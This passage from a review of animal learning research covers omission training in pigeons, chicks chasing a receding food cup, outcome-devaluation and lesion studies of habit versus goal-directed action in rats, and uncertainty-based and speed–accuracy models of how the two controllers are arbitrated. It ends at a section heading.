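This would matter little if pecking under the omission rule earned a reward that the experimenters had overlooked. One plausible candidate is the light's going off, which coincides with the arrival of grain on trials without a peck. It might therefore become a conditioned reinforcer, something rewarding only because the animal has experienced it together with food. In the original procedure a peck turned the light off at once, so each peck would have earned this small reward even as it cancelled the larger one. Negative automaintenance would then be ordinary operant behavior.

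Schwartz noted in 1972 that this idea could also explain why the Williams and Williams birds pecked on and off. Each peck turns the light off without grain, which weakens the hidden reward, so pecking subsides. More trials then end with the light going off and grain arriving together, so the hidden reward recovers and pecking returns.

To test whether the light's going off rewarded pecking, Schwartz left the key lit during the 4 seconds in which the pigeon could eat. The light now went off when the meal ended, so its going off should have been unpleasant, if anything. A peck still cancelled the grain for all four pigeons. It also turned the light off for two of them, but for the other two the light stayed on for its full 6 seconds, so pecking changed nothing the bird could see. The first pair pecked on 50 and 47 percent of trials and the second pair on 66 and 65 percent, so removing the supposed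 reward had not reduced pecking.

Hursh, Navarick and Fantino reached the opposite conclusion in 1974, with more birds. Their key also lit up for 6 seconds, about every 30 seconds on average. Under an omission rule, seven of their twelve pigeons never developed pecking. The researchers moved four of the other five to a procedure in which a peck could not turn the light off immediately, and three of the four stopped pecking. Much of those three birds' earlier pecking seems to have depended on the light going off when they pecked.

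In Schwartz's experiment, unlike the other, the key stayed lit while the birds ate, which could help explain the different results. Schwartz thought this overlap had strengthened the connection between key and grain. A light that only precedes food may produce a Pavlovian tendency too weak to keep a bird pecking without a hidden reward. Chance differences among pigeons could also explain much of the discrepancy, since one experiment used two birds and the other used four.

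In *Automaintenance without stimulus-change reinforcement*, Myerson and colleagues (1979) replied to Hursh and colleagues by making each peck postpone both the grain and the light's going off, which was the supposed reward for pecking. The pigeons still pecked, which is good evidence that the light's going off does not explain the pecking. It is weaker evidence against reward in general, because the postponed grain did eventually arrive, and food that follows a peck after a delay could still reward it.

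### Pigeons that stop

A different objection is that the effect is small. Other researchers took eight pigeons, some new to experiments and some with several years of experience, and switched them from a schedule on which pecking led to food to an omission rule like the original one. Pecking fell markedly, quickly in the new birds and much more slowly in the experienced ones, and six of the eight eventually pecked little or not at all. They pecked consistently again when the old schedule returned, so they had not lost their appetite or their ability to peck.

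The slow decline in the experienced birds looks like a fading habit, so some of the pecking that persists after long training for food may be habitual rather than Pavlovian. This explanation does not apply to the ten Williams and Williams birds that started with the omission rule, because they had never earned food by pecking the key.

Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006), in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective*, varied the earlier training of twelve pigeons. Some had 14 to 16 sessions with a light that led to food whether they pecked or not, some had 168 to 237 such sessions, and others had 4 to 10 sessions of instrumental training. All then had 17 to 27 sessions of omission training. Pecking almost disappeared regardless of the earlier training, dropping to an average of 1.3 pecks per minute.

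Pigeons occasionally peck at keys even when pecking has no consequences, so Sanabria and colleagues also estimated the level at which the declining rate of pecking would settle. They assumed that the rate approaches this level exponentially, closing the same fraction of the remaining gap in each equal stretch of training. The resulting curves matched the birds' records closely, and the estimated final rates were close to the rate expected of an untrained pigeon.

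Their figure is hard to compare with the earlier ones. As Lesaint and colleagues describe the procedure, the light stayed on for a fixed time and food came only if the bird had not touched the key throughout, so a bird could peck many times in one trial. A Williams and Williams bird could peck only once. If the 1.3 pecks came per minute of lit key and the light lasted 6 seconds, as in the 1969 experiment, the birds would have pecked roughly once every eight trials and lost at most an eighth of their food, compared with 47 to 66 percent for Schwartz's four birds.

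| Experiment | Pigeons | Effect of a peck on the light | Pecking under omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Williams, first experiment | 10 with omission from the start | Turned it off at once | Nine continued, at widely differing levels |
| Schwartz (key lit during the meal) | 2 | Turned it off at once | On 47 and 50 percent of trials |
| Schwartz (key lit during the meal) | 2 | None | On 65 and 66 percent of trials |
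| Hursh and colleagues, first procedure | 12 | Turned it off at once | Five developed pecking |
| Hursh and colleagues, second procedure | 4 of those five | Could not turn it off at once | Three stopped |
| Eight pigeons with mixed experience | 8 | Ended the trial at once | Six nearly or completely stopped |
| Sanabria and colleagues | 12 | None | 1.3 pecks per minute on average |

No single difference in procedure explains why these results differ. Control over the light is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep birds pecking. Schwartz's two most persistent birds had no such control, and six of the eight pigeons with mixed experience stopped even though their pecks ended the trial. The length of earlier training affected how fast some birds stopped, but had little effect on how much Sanabria and colleagues' birds pecked in the end. Lesaint and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement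 to differences among the birds. They suggest that, as with rats, some pigeons are drawn to the signal and others to the feeder.

Many pigeons learn to stop pecking when it loses them food, and some hardly start, so it is wrong to say that pigeons simply can't help pecking. But the later experiments do not cast doubt on autoshaping, nor do they account for the birds that kept pecking. The clearest evidence of such persistence comes from only two pigeons, for which Schwartz removed every visible effect of a peck except the loss of food.

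This variability is less of a problem for a theory of competing controllers than for one in which consequences alone determine behavior. If a Pavlovian tendency to peck and a learned tendency to hold back are fairly close in strength, a modest change in the procedure or the bird could change which one prevails. But this flexibility also makes the theory easy to fit after the fact. Predicting whether a given pigeon will stop requires an independent measure of each controller's strength.

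### Food that retreats

A lit key is only a sign of food, and the pigeon has to learn the omission rule from the absence of grain. *An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986) describes a conflict in which the food is in plain view and the animal can see the effect of each step. Hershberger did the work for a 1962 doctoral dissertation, before anyone had reported autoshaping.

Forty hungry chicks had to reach a food cup in a straight alley. Photocells tracked each chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did. If the cup was 20 centimeters away and the chick ran 10 centimeters toward it, the cup retreated 20 centimeters and the gap grew to 30. If the chick walked 10 centimeters away from it, the cup followed by 20 and the gap shrank to 10. These chicks could therefore reach the food only by walking away from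 it for a distance equal to the original gap.

For the other 20 chicks, the controls, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so walking toward it reduced the gap to g − x/2. These chicks also faced a moving cup, but they could reach it by walking toward it for twice the original distance.

The chicks had walked very little and lived in small cages that were dark except for 5 minutes in every hour. On the fourth day Hershberger placed each chick beside the stationary cup 20 times and let it eat for several seconds, and he did so five more times the next day. Testing then ran for ten days, with ten trials a day. On each trial the chick had a minute to reach the cup. Every chick began 7.6 centimeters from the cup and started farther away after four successes in a row.

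Half of the chicks in each condition saw only the cup move, and the other half saw the walls around them move with it. When approach drove the food away, chicks succeeded on 35 percent of trials if only the cup moved and 22 percent if the walls moved too. Controls succeeded on 99 and 94 percent, and every control did better than every chick whose approach drove the food away. On the last day Hershberger switched the motor off, and every group then reached the cup on at least 96 percent of trials, which showed that the chicks could walk well and wanted the food.

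In the group that saw only the cup move, all but one of the chicks managed at some stage to get to the food reliably from the farthest start. They did it by walking to a piece of glitter tape on the wall, which marked the spot where the cup would meet them. With more practice they got worse, because they began to turn toward the cup too early and then chased it. Eventually many of them did little except run back and forth after the cup. The Brelands' pigs had also performed well at first and then got worse with practice.

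This decline counts against the simplest explanation, that walking away from food is too difficult for a young chick to learn. But a chick sometimes snatched a beakful of food while chasing the receding cup. Pigeons under an omission rule never got food for a peck, so in this respect the chicks are weaker evidence that a response can persist without reward.

Hershberger's experiment tested the theory that animals act to bring about an intended perception, here the sight of the cup getting closer, and adjust their movements by what they see. When the cup moves twice as far as the chick, each correction makes the error larger. Hershberger did not appeal to a Pavlovian controller, but Lesaint and colleagues count the chicks among the cases that may reflect a conflict between Pavlovian and instrumental systems. On either account, the sight of the cup should cause the chicks' difficulty.

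One chick's solution supports this. It was in the group whose surroundings moved with the cup, and half of that group never mastered even the nearest starting position. This chick stood sideways in the alley with its head up, looking at the wall above the cup. It sidestepped until the glitter tape over the cup was straight ahead, then lowered its head and ate. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. When it lowered its head in the wrong place and saw the cup off to one side, it chased the cup away as the other chicks did.

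## Separating goal-directed action from habit, 1981–2004

The pigeons and chicks kept making responses that lost them food. Psychologists had argued for much longer about ordinary instrumental actions, which do get food. They agreed that a rat presses a lever more often once pressing has produced food, but disagreed about whether the rat knows what pressing will produce.

### Bonds and maps

Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect held that a reward strengthens the connection between the surroundings and whatever the animal has just done in them, so the same surroundings become more likely to produce the same response (Perez and Dickinson, 2019, *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*). On this account, the animal afterward keeps no record of what the reward was.

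Edward Tolman thought that animals learn what leads to what, and that a rat in a maze has a map of it. Dolan and Dayan recount his caricature of the rival theory, in which the rat responds "helplessly" to one stimulus after another. The classic evidence for Tolman's view came from rats that had explored a maze with no food in it. When food later appeared, they learned the way to it faster than rats new to the maze, although no reward had strengthened any of their earlier turns.

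Mazes were a poor test, both because of the doubt about Pavlovian approach and because rats may have special abilities for navigation. Dolan and Dayan describe a cleaner test with a lever. Thirsty rats pressed for either plain water or a sodium solution. The experimenters later deprived both groups of salt and let them press without giving them liquid. The rats that had worked for sodium pressed more, so they had learned that their drink was salty before they needed salt.

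### Poisoning the pellets

Outcome devaluation makes a wanted food unwanted, the reverse of the salt experiment. The first attempts to reduce lever pressing this way, in the 1970s and in 1980, all failed. Rats kept pressing the lever for food they would no longer eat, as Thorndike's theory predicts.

In 1981 Adams and Dickinson obtained the opposite result. As Perez and Dickinson describe the experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, while the other kind arrived for free. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one kind, repeating this until the rats refused it. For some rats this was the kind they had earned by pressing, and for the others it was the free kind. The experimenters then returned the lever but delivered no pellets. The rats that had learned to refuse the earned pellets pressed less than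 those that had learned to refuse the free ones.

Every rat had fallen ill and come to dislike one kind of pellet from the same chamber, so nausea, a weaker appetite or a dislike of the chamber can't explain the difference. The groups differed only in whether the lever had produced the pellet they now disliked, and a rat that learned as Thorndike described would not have learned which pellet the lever produced.

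However, the rats did not stop pressing altogether. Adams and Dickinson suspected that the remaining presses were habitual, which would mean that goal-directed action and habit both contributed to the same animal's pressing of the same lever.

### Why the earlier experiments had failed

The unsuccessful experiments had all used interval schedules, in which a pellet becomes available after some time has passed and the next press collects it. Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of producing a pellet. Perez and Dickinson compare the two by how the rate of reward, Y, depends on the rate of pressing, B. On a ratio schedule with a probability n of reward per press,

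Y = nB

and on an interval schedule, approximately,

Y = B / (tB + a)

where t is the average interval and a depends on the animal's pattern of pressing. Suppose that the ratio schedule pays for one press in 20. A rat that goes from 20 to 40 presses a minute then doubles its income from one pellet a minute to two. On an interval schedule with t = 1 minute and a = 1, the same extra effort raises its income only from 0.95 to 0.98 pellets a minute. A rat on the ratio schedule can find out that pressing more brings more food, whereas a rat on the interval schedule has little chance to notice this once it presses at a moderate speed.

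In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues tested the effect of the reward schedule by matching each ratio-trained rat's chance of reward per press to what an interval-trained partner had obtained. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio-trained rats. The result was the same when they matched pellets per minute instead, so the difference can't be due simply to how often a press produced food or how much food the rats got.

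After devaluation, the ratio-trained rats pressed about as much as the interval-trained ones. Perez and Dickinson infer that both groups had equally strong habits and that the ratio-trained rats also had a goal-directed component to their pressing, which devaluation removed. If this is right, the contributions of the two controllers add, at least under these conditions, and neither controller has to suppress the other.

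### The effect of long training

Adams reported in 1982 that long training makes lever pressing insensitive to devaluation of the outcome, even on ratio schedules. Several later experiments found the same, but others did not.

A 2003 experiment compared short and long training within each rat. The rats learned to press one lever in one chamber for food pellets and another lever in a different chamber for sugar solution, or the reverse. They earned about 500 rewards on one lever and 50 on the other. By the end of training, the control rats pressed the lever with more training 15.0 times a minute and the other 8.9 times. The experimenters then let each rat eat or drink one of the rewards for an hour and tested both levers without reward. Two days later, they repeated the procedure with the other reward.

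The control rats pressed the newer lever less when they had just filled up on the reward it produced than when they had filled up on the other reward. On the familiar lever, it made no difference which reward they had filled up on. The same rats were therefore goal-directed in one chamber and habitual in the other on the same day, so the change with training is specific to the action rather than general to the rat.

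Dickinson's explanation, which Perez and Dickinson develop, is that a practiced rat presses at a steady rate. While a rat is still learning, it presses a lot in some minutes and little in others, and more food arrives in the busy minutes. Once its pressing is steady, this variation disappears and so does the rat's evidence that food depends on pressing. The goal-directed contribution then shrinks while the habit continues to grow. On this account, long training matters only because it usually weakens the correlation the rat experiences between pressing and food.

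### Food that comes anyway

Contingency degradation, the companion test to devaluation, delivers food whether or not the rat presses. In a 1980 experiment, Hammond fixed the probability of food for the first press in each second and varied the probability of food at the end of any second without a press. When the two probabilities were equal, rats that had learned to press did not keep pressing.

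Perez and Dickinson point out that free food takes time to eat, and a rat can't press while it is eating. Balleine and Dickinson dealt with this problem in 1998 by varying the type of free food. At first, each press had a 5 percent chance of producing one kind of food. They then added free food, which had a 5 percent chance of arriving in each second without a press. Some rats got free food of the same kind they earned by pressing, and others got a different kind. Both groups had to spend time eating, but the rats that got the same food for free pressed less.

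If the free food differs from the earned food, the rat still gains by pressing, because only the lever provides the earned food. A rat that merely repeats rewarded actions would respond the same way to both kinds of free food. But a rat that eats a lot of one food also tires of it, so free food of the same kind may have reduced the value of the earned food as well as making it available without pressing. This is a reason to repeat the comparison later without any food. On either interpretation, the rat must know which food its presses had produced.

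### Two levers

Lever pressing does not always become habitual with training. Perez and Dickinson describe a 2010 experiment in which Kosaki and Dickinson gave rats a choice between two levers, one for grain pellets and one for sugar solution, both on interval schedules. These rats' pressing remained sensitive to devaluation, even when only one lever was present during the test. Other rats pressed a single lever for one of the foods, on the same kind of schedule, and received the other food at the same rate without having to press. Their pressing was insensitive to devaluation.

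Drummond and Niv offer two reasons why a choice might keep behavior goal-directed. First, the rat divides its practice between the levers, so each habit grows more slowly. Second, if both levers have been equally rewarding, their stored values don't favor either one, so the rat may have to consider what each produces. The second reason cannot be the whole explanation, because the rats trained with two levers remained goal-directed in a test that offered no choice.

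Dickinson's correlation account may explain the result better. A rat that moves between two levers gets no food from a lever while it is away from it, so it continues to experience a correlation between pressing and food. The account also fits a 2010 report by DeRusso and colleagues. On fixed-interval schedules, where animals press little just after a reward and more as the next one approaches, pressing stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training. On random-interval schedules, which produce a steadier rate, pressing became habitual.

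The control rats in the 2003 experiment also had two levers and two rewards, but they formed a habit. They never had both levers in the same chamber, so they could not switch between them, and each lever was in effect a separate single-lever task.

### Actions close to the reward

Devaluing the food also affects an action differently depending on the action's position in a sequence. The reason is disputed, partly because a rat may have to taste the food again before it acts on the food's new value.

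*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution and then fell ill once. The rats pressed less afterward only if they had tasted the solution again before the test. Balleine and colleagues call this incentive learning. On their account, the illness makes the solution taste bad, but the rat discovers this only by drinking it. Rats in the 1981 experiments had already had this experience, because they ate the pellets several times during devaluation.

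Rescorla, however, found that one illness was enough to reduce responding without a second taste of the food. Balleine and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the apparatus, because their own rats had to push a panel to reach the food after pressing the lever and Rescorla's did not. Illness reduced panel pushing at once, whether or not the rats had tasted the food again. In another experiment, removing the panel made lever pressing respond directly to a change in hunger. The last action before the food therefore seemed to change without a second taste.

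Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats on a sequence of two actions, pressing a lever and pulling a chain. Half the rats pressed first and half pulled first. Immediately after a session in which the sequence earned sugar solution, the researchers injected eight rats with lithium chloride, which causes illness. They injected the other eight six hours later, too late for the rats to connect the illness with the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the two groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second action less.

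Drummond and Niv interpret this pattern as habitual control of the first action and goal-directed control of the second. They suggest that a rat can more easily work out the consequences of an action when the food is only one step away. But the second experiment by Balleine and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this interpretation. All the rats fell ill immediately after working for sugar, and then half of them tasted the sugar again while the other half drank water. Tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but had no effect on the second. If the first action were a habit, it should not have changed, because the rats did not perform it between tasting the sugar and the test.

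Balleine and colleagues conclude that the first action depends on the value the rat has learned by tasting, and that the second responds to devaluation through a Pavlovian process. On this interpretation, the action farther from the food is the better example of goal-directed control. The Pavlovian controller may also influence actions near the food, which could explain why they respond more readily to devaluation. The experiment provides little evidence about the effects of very long training, because the rats had worked for sugar in only one session.

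Whether rats have tasted the food while full also matters for the overtraining effect. In experiments from 1995, researchers devalued food pellets by testing rats when they were no longer hungry. After moderate training, rats pressed the lever less if they had previously eaten the pellets while full. After long training, this experience had no effect because the rats had eaten so many pellets while hungry, not because they had pressed so many times. Overtrained rats did press less if they were full when given additional pellets before the test. Some apparent habits may therefore be goal-directed actions for a food that the rat still believes to be good.

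### Damage to the brain

If goal-directed action and habit depend on different controllers, brain damage might remove one and leave the other. A single lesion can't show that the controllers are separate, because it may simply make rats worse at adjusting to change. Opposite effects from two lesions, called a double dissociation, are much harder to explain that way.

In the 2003 experiment with two levers, the experimenters used a toxin before training to damage either the prelimbic cortex or the infralimbic cortex, two neighboring areas at the front of the brain. Control rats had surgery without the toxin. After the experimenters checked the lesions, 10 rats with prelimbic damage, 7 with infralimbic damage and 10 controls remained.

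Rats with prelimbic damage behaved habitually on both levers, even the one on which they had earned only 50 rewards. Rats with infralimbic damage remained goal-directed on both, even after about 500 rewards. The groups had learned to press equally quickly. All of them refused the reward they had just filled up on, so the rats with prelimbic damage knew they no longer wanted it, but they did not use this knowledge when they pressed.

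Balleine and Dickinson had already found in 1998, using less selective lesions, that prelimbic damage makes lever pressing insensitive to devaluation. Dolan and Dayan add that the damage also removes sensitivity to contingency degradation, and that it disrupts goal-directed action only if it occurs before training. The area therefore seems necessary for learning what an action produces, but not for using that knowledge later.

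Lesions of the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex, produced similar results. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) trained rats on interval schedules, which normally produce habits. Lithium chloride gave control rats and rats with dorsolateral damage a similar aversion to the sugar. The controls still pressed the lever for it, while the lesioned rats pressed less.

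*The role of the dorsomedial striatum in instrumental conditioning* (2005) reports the opposite effect from damage to the back part of the dorsomedial striatum, which lies nearer the middle of the brain. Rats pressed two levers for two different foods, which normally keeps pressing goal-directed. After the damage, their pressing was insensitive to both devaluation and contingency degradation. Temporarily inactivating the area had a similar effect, so unlike the prelimbic cortex, it seems necessary for both learning and performing goal-directed actions.

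| Damaged area | Training | Control rats after devaluation | Rats with damage after devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prelimbic cortex | 50 rewards | Press less | Keep pressing |
| Posterior dorsomedial striatum | Two levers for two foods | Press less | Keep pressing |
| Infralimbic cortex | About 500 rewards | Keep pressing | Press less |
| Dorsolateral striatum | Interval schedules | Keep pressing | Press less |

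The prefrontal evidence is stronger than the striatal evidence because one experiment produced both prefrontal effects with the same training and test, whereas the striatal comparison combines experiments that trained rats differently. The anatomy is also clearer for goal-directed control. The prelimbic cortex connects to the dorsomedial striatum, but Dolan and Dayan know of no direct connection from the infralimbic cortex to the dorsolateral striatum.

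None of the prefrontal lesions changed how the rats approached the food tray. After filling up on a reward, rats in every group visited the tray less in the chamber where they had earned that reward, regardless of how long they had trained there. So a control rat could press a lever out of habit while visiting the tray less. This fits the view that tray visits are largely Pavlovian and depend on neither of the two instrumental controllers.

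### Overruled or erased

A rat that presses a lever out of habit may have lost its knowledge of what the lever produces, or it may still have that knowledge but no longer act on it. The lesion results just described don't show which is true, because the experimenters made the infralimbic and dorsolateral lesions before training, and rats with such damage may never have formed a normal habit.

Temporary inactivation after training is more informative. In another experiment from 2003, researchers trained rats until their lever pressing was habitual, then inactivated the infralimbic cortex with a drug for the test. Pressing became sensitive to devaluation again. The test provided no food, so the rats could not have relearned what the lever produced and must have kept that knowledge throughout the long training. This suggests that habit had overridden goal-directed control without erasing the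 knowledge it depends on.

This result counts against the idea that the goal-directed contribution shrinks to almost nothing as pressing becomes steady, because removing the habit should then leave hardly any pressing for devaluation to reduce. But it does not show that the goal-directed controller was active throughout training. The controller might have stopped evaluating the lever during long training and started again only when the habit was removed.

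Habits seem to develop well before they show in behavior. After just 50 rewards, the rats with prelimbic damage pressed habitually, while the controls' pressing was still goal-directed, but the two groups' rates of pressing did not differ reliably. Unless the damage itself speeds up habit learning, a healthy rat probably has a usable habit by then too.

*The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior's Status*, a later thesis, describes rats that made the same response as a goal-directed action in one setting and as a habit in another. Inactivating the infralimbic cortex turned the goal-directed response into a habit, the reverse of its effect in the overtrained rats. The area may therefore help select whichever controller has come to govern an action in a given setting, rather than always favoring habit.

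## Arbitration by uncertainty, 2005–2018

If an overtrained rat still has the knowledge needed for goal-directed pressing, something must determine whether that knowledge or habit controls its behavior. Daw and colleagues saw few answers to why a brain should have more than one controller, or to how it should choose an action when the controllers disagree.

In the 2005 model, the habitual and goal-directed controllers estimate values by different methods, which go wrong under different conditions. An animal therefore does best with both, provided it uses whichever is likely to be more accurate at the time. Both controllers pursue the same rewards, and habit takes over only where it probably gives the better estimate, whereas some economists had described impulse or emotion interfering with a rational planner.

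### How each controller goes wrong

Both controllers estimate the same quantity, Q(s, a). This is the probability of eventually getting a reward if the animal takes action a in situation s and chooses as well as possible from then on. The definition refers to itself:

Q(s, a) = R(s), if the trial ends in s

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′), otherwise

R(s) is the probability of reward when the trial ends in situation s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. The sum covers every situation that might come next, and "max" selects the best action available there. Suppose a press delivers a pellet 90 percent of the time, the animal then gets it by visiting the tray 95 percent of the time, and a failed press ends the trial. The visit is worth 0.95, and the press is worth 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

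The model's goal-directed controller learns T and R and does this calculation whenever the animal has to choose. Daw and colleagues call this tree search, because the possible consequences branch at each step. The habitual controller, or cache, stores an estimate of Q for each action and never learns T.

Both controllers start with no knowledge of the task and learn from limited, noisy experience. Because the task may change without warning, both give less weight to older observations. This limits how much experience effectively counts, so neither controller's uncertainty falls to zero, however long training lasts.

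An animal searching a large tree would also have to skip some branches, which would make its estimates less accurate. Daw and colleagues did not model the skipping itself, but added some random error, which they call computational noise, at each step of the search. Estimates for actions further from the reward therefore contain more noise.

Looking up a cached value adds almost no noise, but the value may be wrong, because new information about the food takes several runs through the task to reach the cached value of a lever press and may be out of date by then. In tree search, a single observation changes the estimates for every earlier action at once.

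### Choosing between the estimates

For each action, the model's controllers produce a probability distribution over possible values of Q rather than a single number. The mean of the distribution is the controller's estimate, and the variance measures its uncertainty. The arbitration rule compares the two variances for that action and uses the mean from the controller with the smaller one, whether or not that mean is the higher of the two. A softmax rule then turns the winning values into probabilities of choice:

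P(a) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, b))

The sum covers every action b available in the situation. The number β sets how strongly the animal favors the action with the higher value. At β = 0, the animal chooses at random.

The following numbers are invented. A rat can press the lever or go straight to the tray. Going to the tray is always worth 0.10, and β is 5. Each controller's cells give its mean value for pressing, with the variance in parentheses.

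| Stage | Tree search | Cache | Value used | Chance of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early training | 0.70 (0.020) | 0.40 (0.040) | 0.70 | 95% |
| Early training, then devaluation | 0.10 (0.020) | 0.40 (0.040) | 0.10 | 50% |
| Late training | 0.85 (0.012) | 0.80 (0.008) | 0.80 | 97% |
| Late training, then devaluation | 0.10 (0.012) | 0.80 (0.008) | 0.80 | 97% |

After late devaluation, tree search gives the correct low value for pressing, but the rule uses the cached value because its variance is smaller. If a drug then disabled the cache, the low value would take effect at once, as seems to have happened when experimenters inactivated the infralimbic cortex of overtrained rats.

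The last row also shows that the rule can choose the wrong controller. The cache's variance reflects how consistent past experience was, and nothing in that experience predicted the illness. On this theory, a habit that persists after devaluation is an occasional error by a rule that usually works well.

Arbitration depends only on uncertainty about an action's value, which shrinks with experience, and not on risk, which is the unpredictability of each outcome. If a rat knows that exactly half of all lever presses deliver a reward, the value of pressing is certain, even though the rat can't predict the next outcome. Suppose a learner begins by treating every probability of reward as equally likely. After one reward in two presses, its estimate of the probability is 0.5, with a variance of 0.05. After 50 rewards in 100 presses, the estimate is still 0.5, but the variance has fallen to about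 0.002, while the next press remains as unpredictable as before.

### Matching the rat experiments

Daw and colleagues ran 250 simulations of the task with one lever and one food, starting both controllers with equal uncertainty. Tree search soon became more certain than the cache because it makes better use of each observation. But tree search accumulates noise at each step, and the press is two steps from the food, so with more training the cache became more certain and took control. Devaluation therefore reduced simulated pressing after moderate training but not after long training, as in the overtraining experiments.

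In a second set of simulations, pressing a lever earned one food and pulling a chain earned another. The same amount of experience was spread over more situations and actions, leaving less with which to estimate each value. This hurt the cache more than tree search, which kept its early advantage however long training lasted. Rats trained with two actions for two foods also tend to remain goal-directed.

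The third match concerns nearness to the reward. A visit to the tray is one step from the food, so tree search adds little noise, and its estimate of the visit's value remained the more certain one even late in training. Tray visits in the 2003 experiment with prefrontal lesions fit this, but Daw and colleagues call the evidence less persuasive because the effect was statistically significant only across the control rats and the two lesioned groups combined. Tray visits are also probably largely Pavlovian, in which case their sensitivity to devaluation may be unrelated to the uncertainty of an instrumental controller.

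The model reproduces which behaviors change after devaluation, but Daw and colleagues did not try to fit the rats' rates of pressing. The results depend on the amount of computational noise. With no noise, tree search would always be more certain than the cache, and habits would never form. With too much, the cache would also come to control visits to the tray, or pressing in the two-action task. One level of noise produced all three results, which supports the model, but nobody had measured that level in a rat.

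The model also treats a session as a series of separate choices, whereas a rat presses the lever at its own pace. Unlike Dickinson's correlation account, the model therefore does not explain why interval schedules produce habits more readily than ratio schedules.

### Predictions from 2005

Daw and colleagues predicted that brain areas serving a controller would reflect its preferences even while the other controller governed behavior, but that behavior would correlate better with activity in whichever area was in control. They also expected a demanding second task to discourage tree search, and unexpected rule changes to favor it, because such changes leave less relevant experience to learn from. Caching should do relatively well where one situation can lead at random to many others, and tree search where many situations lead to one.

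In incentive learning, some rats have to taste a food again after an illness before they press a lever less for it. Daw and colleagues proposed that the goal-directed controller already has the food's new value, but its estimate is too uncertain to control behavior until the rat tastes the food again. This predicts that rats with a disabled habitual controller should not need the second taste, because their goal-directed controller would have no competitor. The standard account holds that rats learn the new value by tasting the food, so it predicts that these rats should need the second taste as much as any others.

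An experiment could test this by damaging rats' dorsolateral striatum, making the rats ill once after they drink sugar solution, and letting half of them taste it again. The lever press would have to come early in the sequence of actions, because Balleine and colleagues found that illness changes the actions closest to the food even without a second taste.

Experiments with people support the prediction about second tasks. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe one in which participants sometimes had to keep two numbers in mind while making choices. On those trials, their choices showed almost no sign of model-based learning. Arbitration rules other than the uncertainty rule could also explain this result, because a second task could make planning slower or more tiring as well as noisier, and other rules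 give those first two effects more weight.

### The cost of time

In the 2005 model, tree search runs before every choice, even when the result is then not used, so a well-practiced habit would save the animal no time. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, object that practice does make choices faster. Rats in a T-shaped maze often pause at the junction and look from one arm to the other before choosing, but do so much less after long training.

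On their alternative rule, the animal first consults the cache and plans only if planning is likely to be worth the time. Planning about an action is useful only if it changes the choice. It might reveal that an action that looked inferior is really the best, or that the apparent best is worse than the runner-up. If q is the action's true value, the gain from learning it is:

- q − Q(best), if the action looked inferior and q is higher than Q(best)
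- Q(second best) − q, if the action looked best and q is lower than Q(second best)
- zero otherwise

The true value is unknown before planning, so the rule averages the gain over the cache's probability distribution for q. Keramati and colleagues call this average the value of perfect information, or VPI. The animal plans about action a if

VPI(s, a) > R̄ × τ

where τ is the time that planning takes and R̄ is the average reward per unit of time, so the right-hand side is the reward the animal gives up by stopping to think.

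Suppose, using invented numbers, that the left arm is worth 0.6 and the right arm is equally likely to be worth 0.3 or 0.7. Planning about the right arm has an even chance of revealing an improvement of 0.1, so its value of perfect information (VPI) is 0.05. If planning takes one second and the animal earns 0.02 per second, it should plan. If it earns 0.1 per second, it should rely on the cache and go left. With more experience, the cache might narrow the right arm's value to between 0.45 and 0.55. Planning could then no longer change the choice, so its VPI would be zero.

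Keramati and colleagues simulated devaluation and found that responding was sensitive to it after 40 training trials but not after 240. After long training, the simulated animal stopped planning altogether. Their model also reproduced a result from people learning when to respond and when to hold back. People took longer to begin a response while they were learning the rule, and again after it reversed, but the movement itself took the same time throughout. Like people, the model reacted more slowly when there were more options, until practice removed the difference. However, its reaction time grew in proportion to the number of options, whereas people's grows with the logarithm of that number.

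The reaction times are good evidence that planning becomes rarer with practice. They are weaker evidence against the basic idea from 2005, because Daw and colleagues had already suggested that an animal might weigh the benefit of each further step of search against its drawbacks. Keramati and colleagues made that suggestion precise for one drawback, the time that search takes.

Their rule has a different weakness in that it assumes the goal-directed controller is perfectly informed. This cannot be true at the start of a new task, when the controller has no information to plan with. The rule would still select planning then, because the cached values are so uncertain.

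The accounts make different predictions about rats that have trained for a long time with two levers available at once. Keramati and colleagues set these out alongside Dickinson's correlation account:

| After long training | Dickinson | Daw and colleagues | Keramati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lever | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two levers, same food | Habit | Either | Goal-directed |
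| Two levers, different foods of equal value | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Two levers, different foods of clearly unequal value | Habit | Goal-directed | Habit |

By 2011, experiments had supported the shared predictions in the first and third rows, but Keramati and colleagues knew of no tests of the other two. The fourth row separates their rule from the 2005 one most clearly. On their rule, planning is a waste of time when one food is much better, because the cache soon settles which lever to press. On the 2005 rule, the value of one lever does not affect which controller sets the value of the other.

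The speed–accuracy rule also implies that an overtrained rat should become goal-directed again partway through a devaluation test. No food comes during the test, so the average reward falls and the rat gives up less by taking time to think. The cached values of the actions also move closer together, which makes thinking more useful. An experimenter would need a comparison group to tell this change from the usual decline in unrewarded pressing.

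### Learning which controller is reliable

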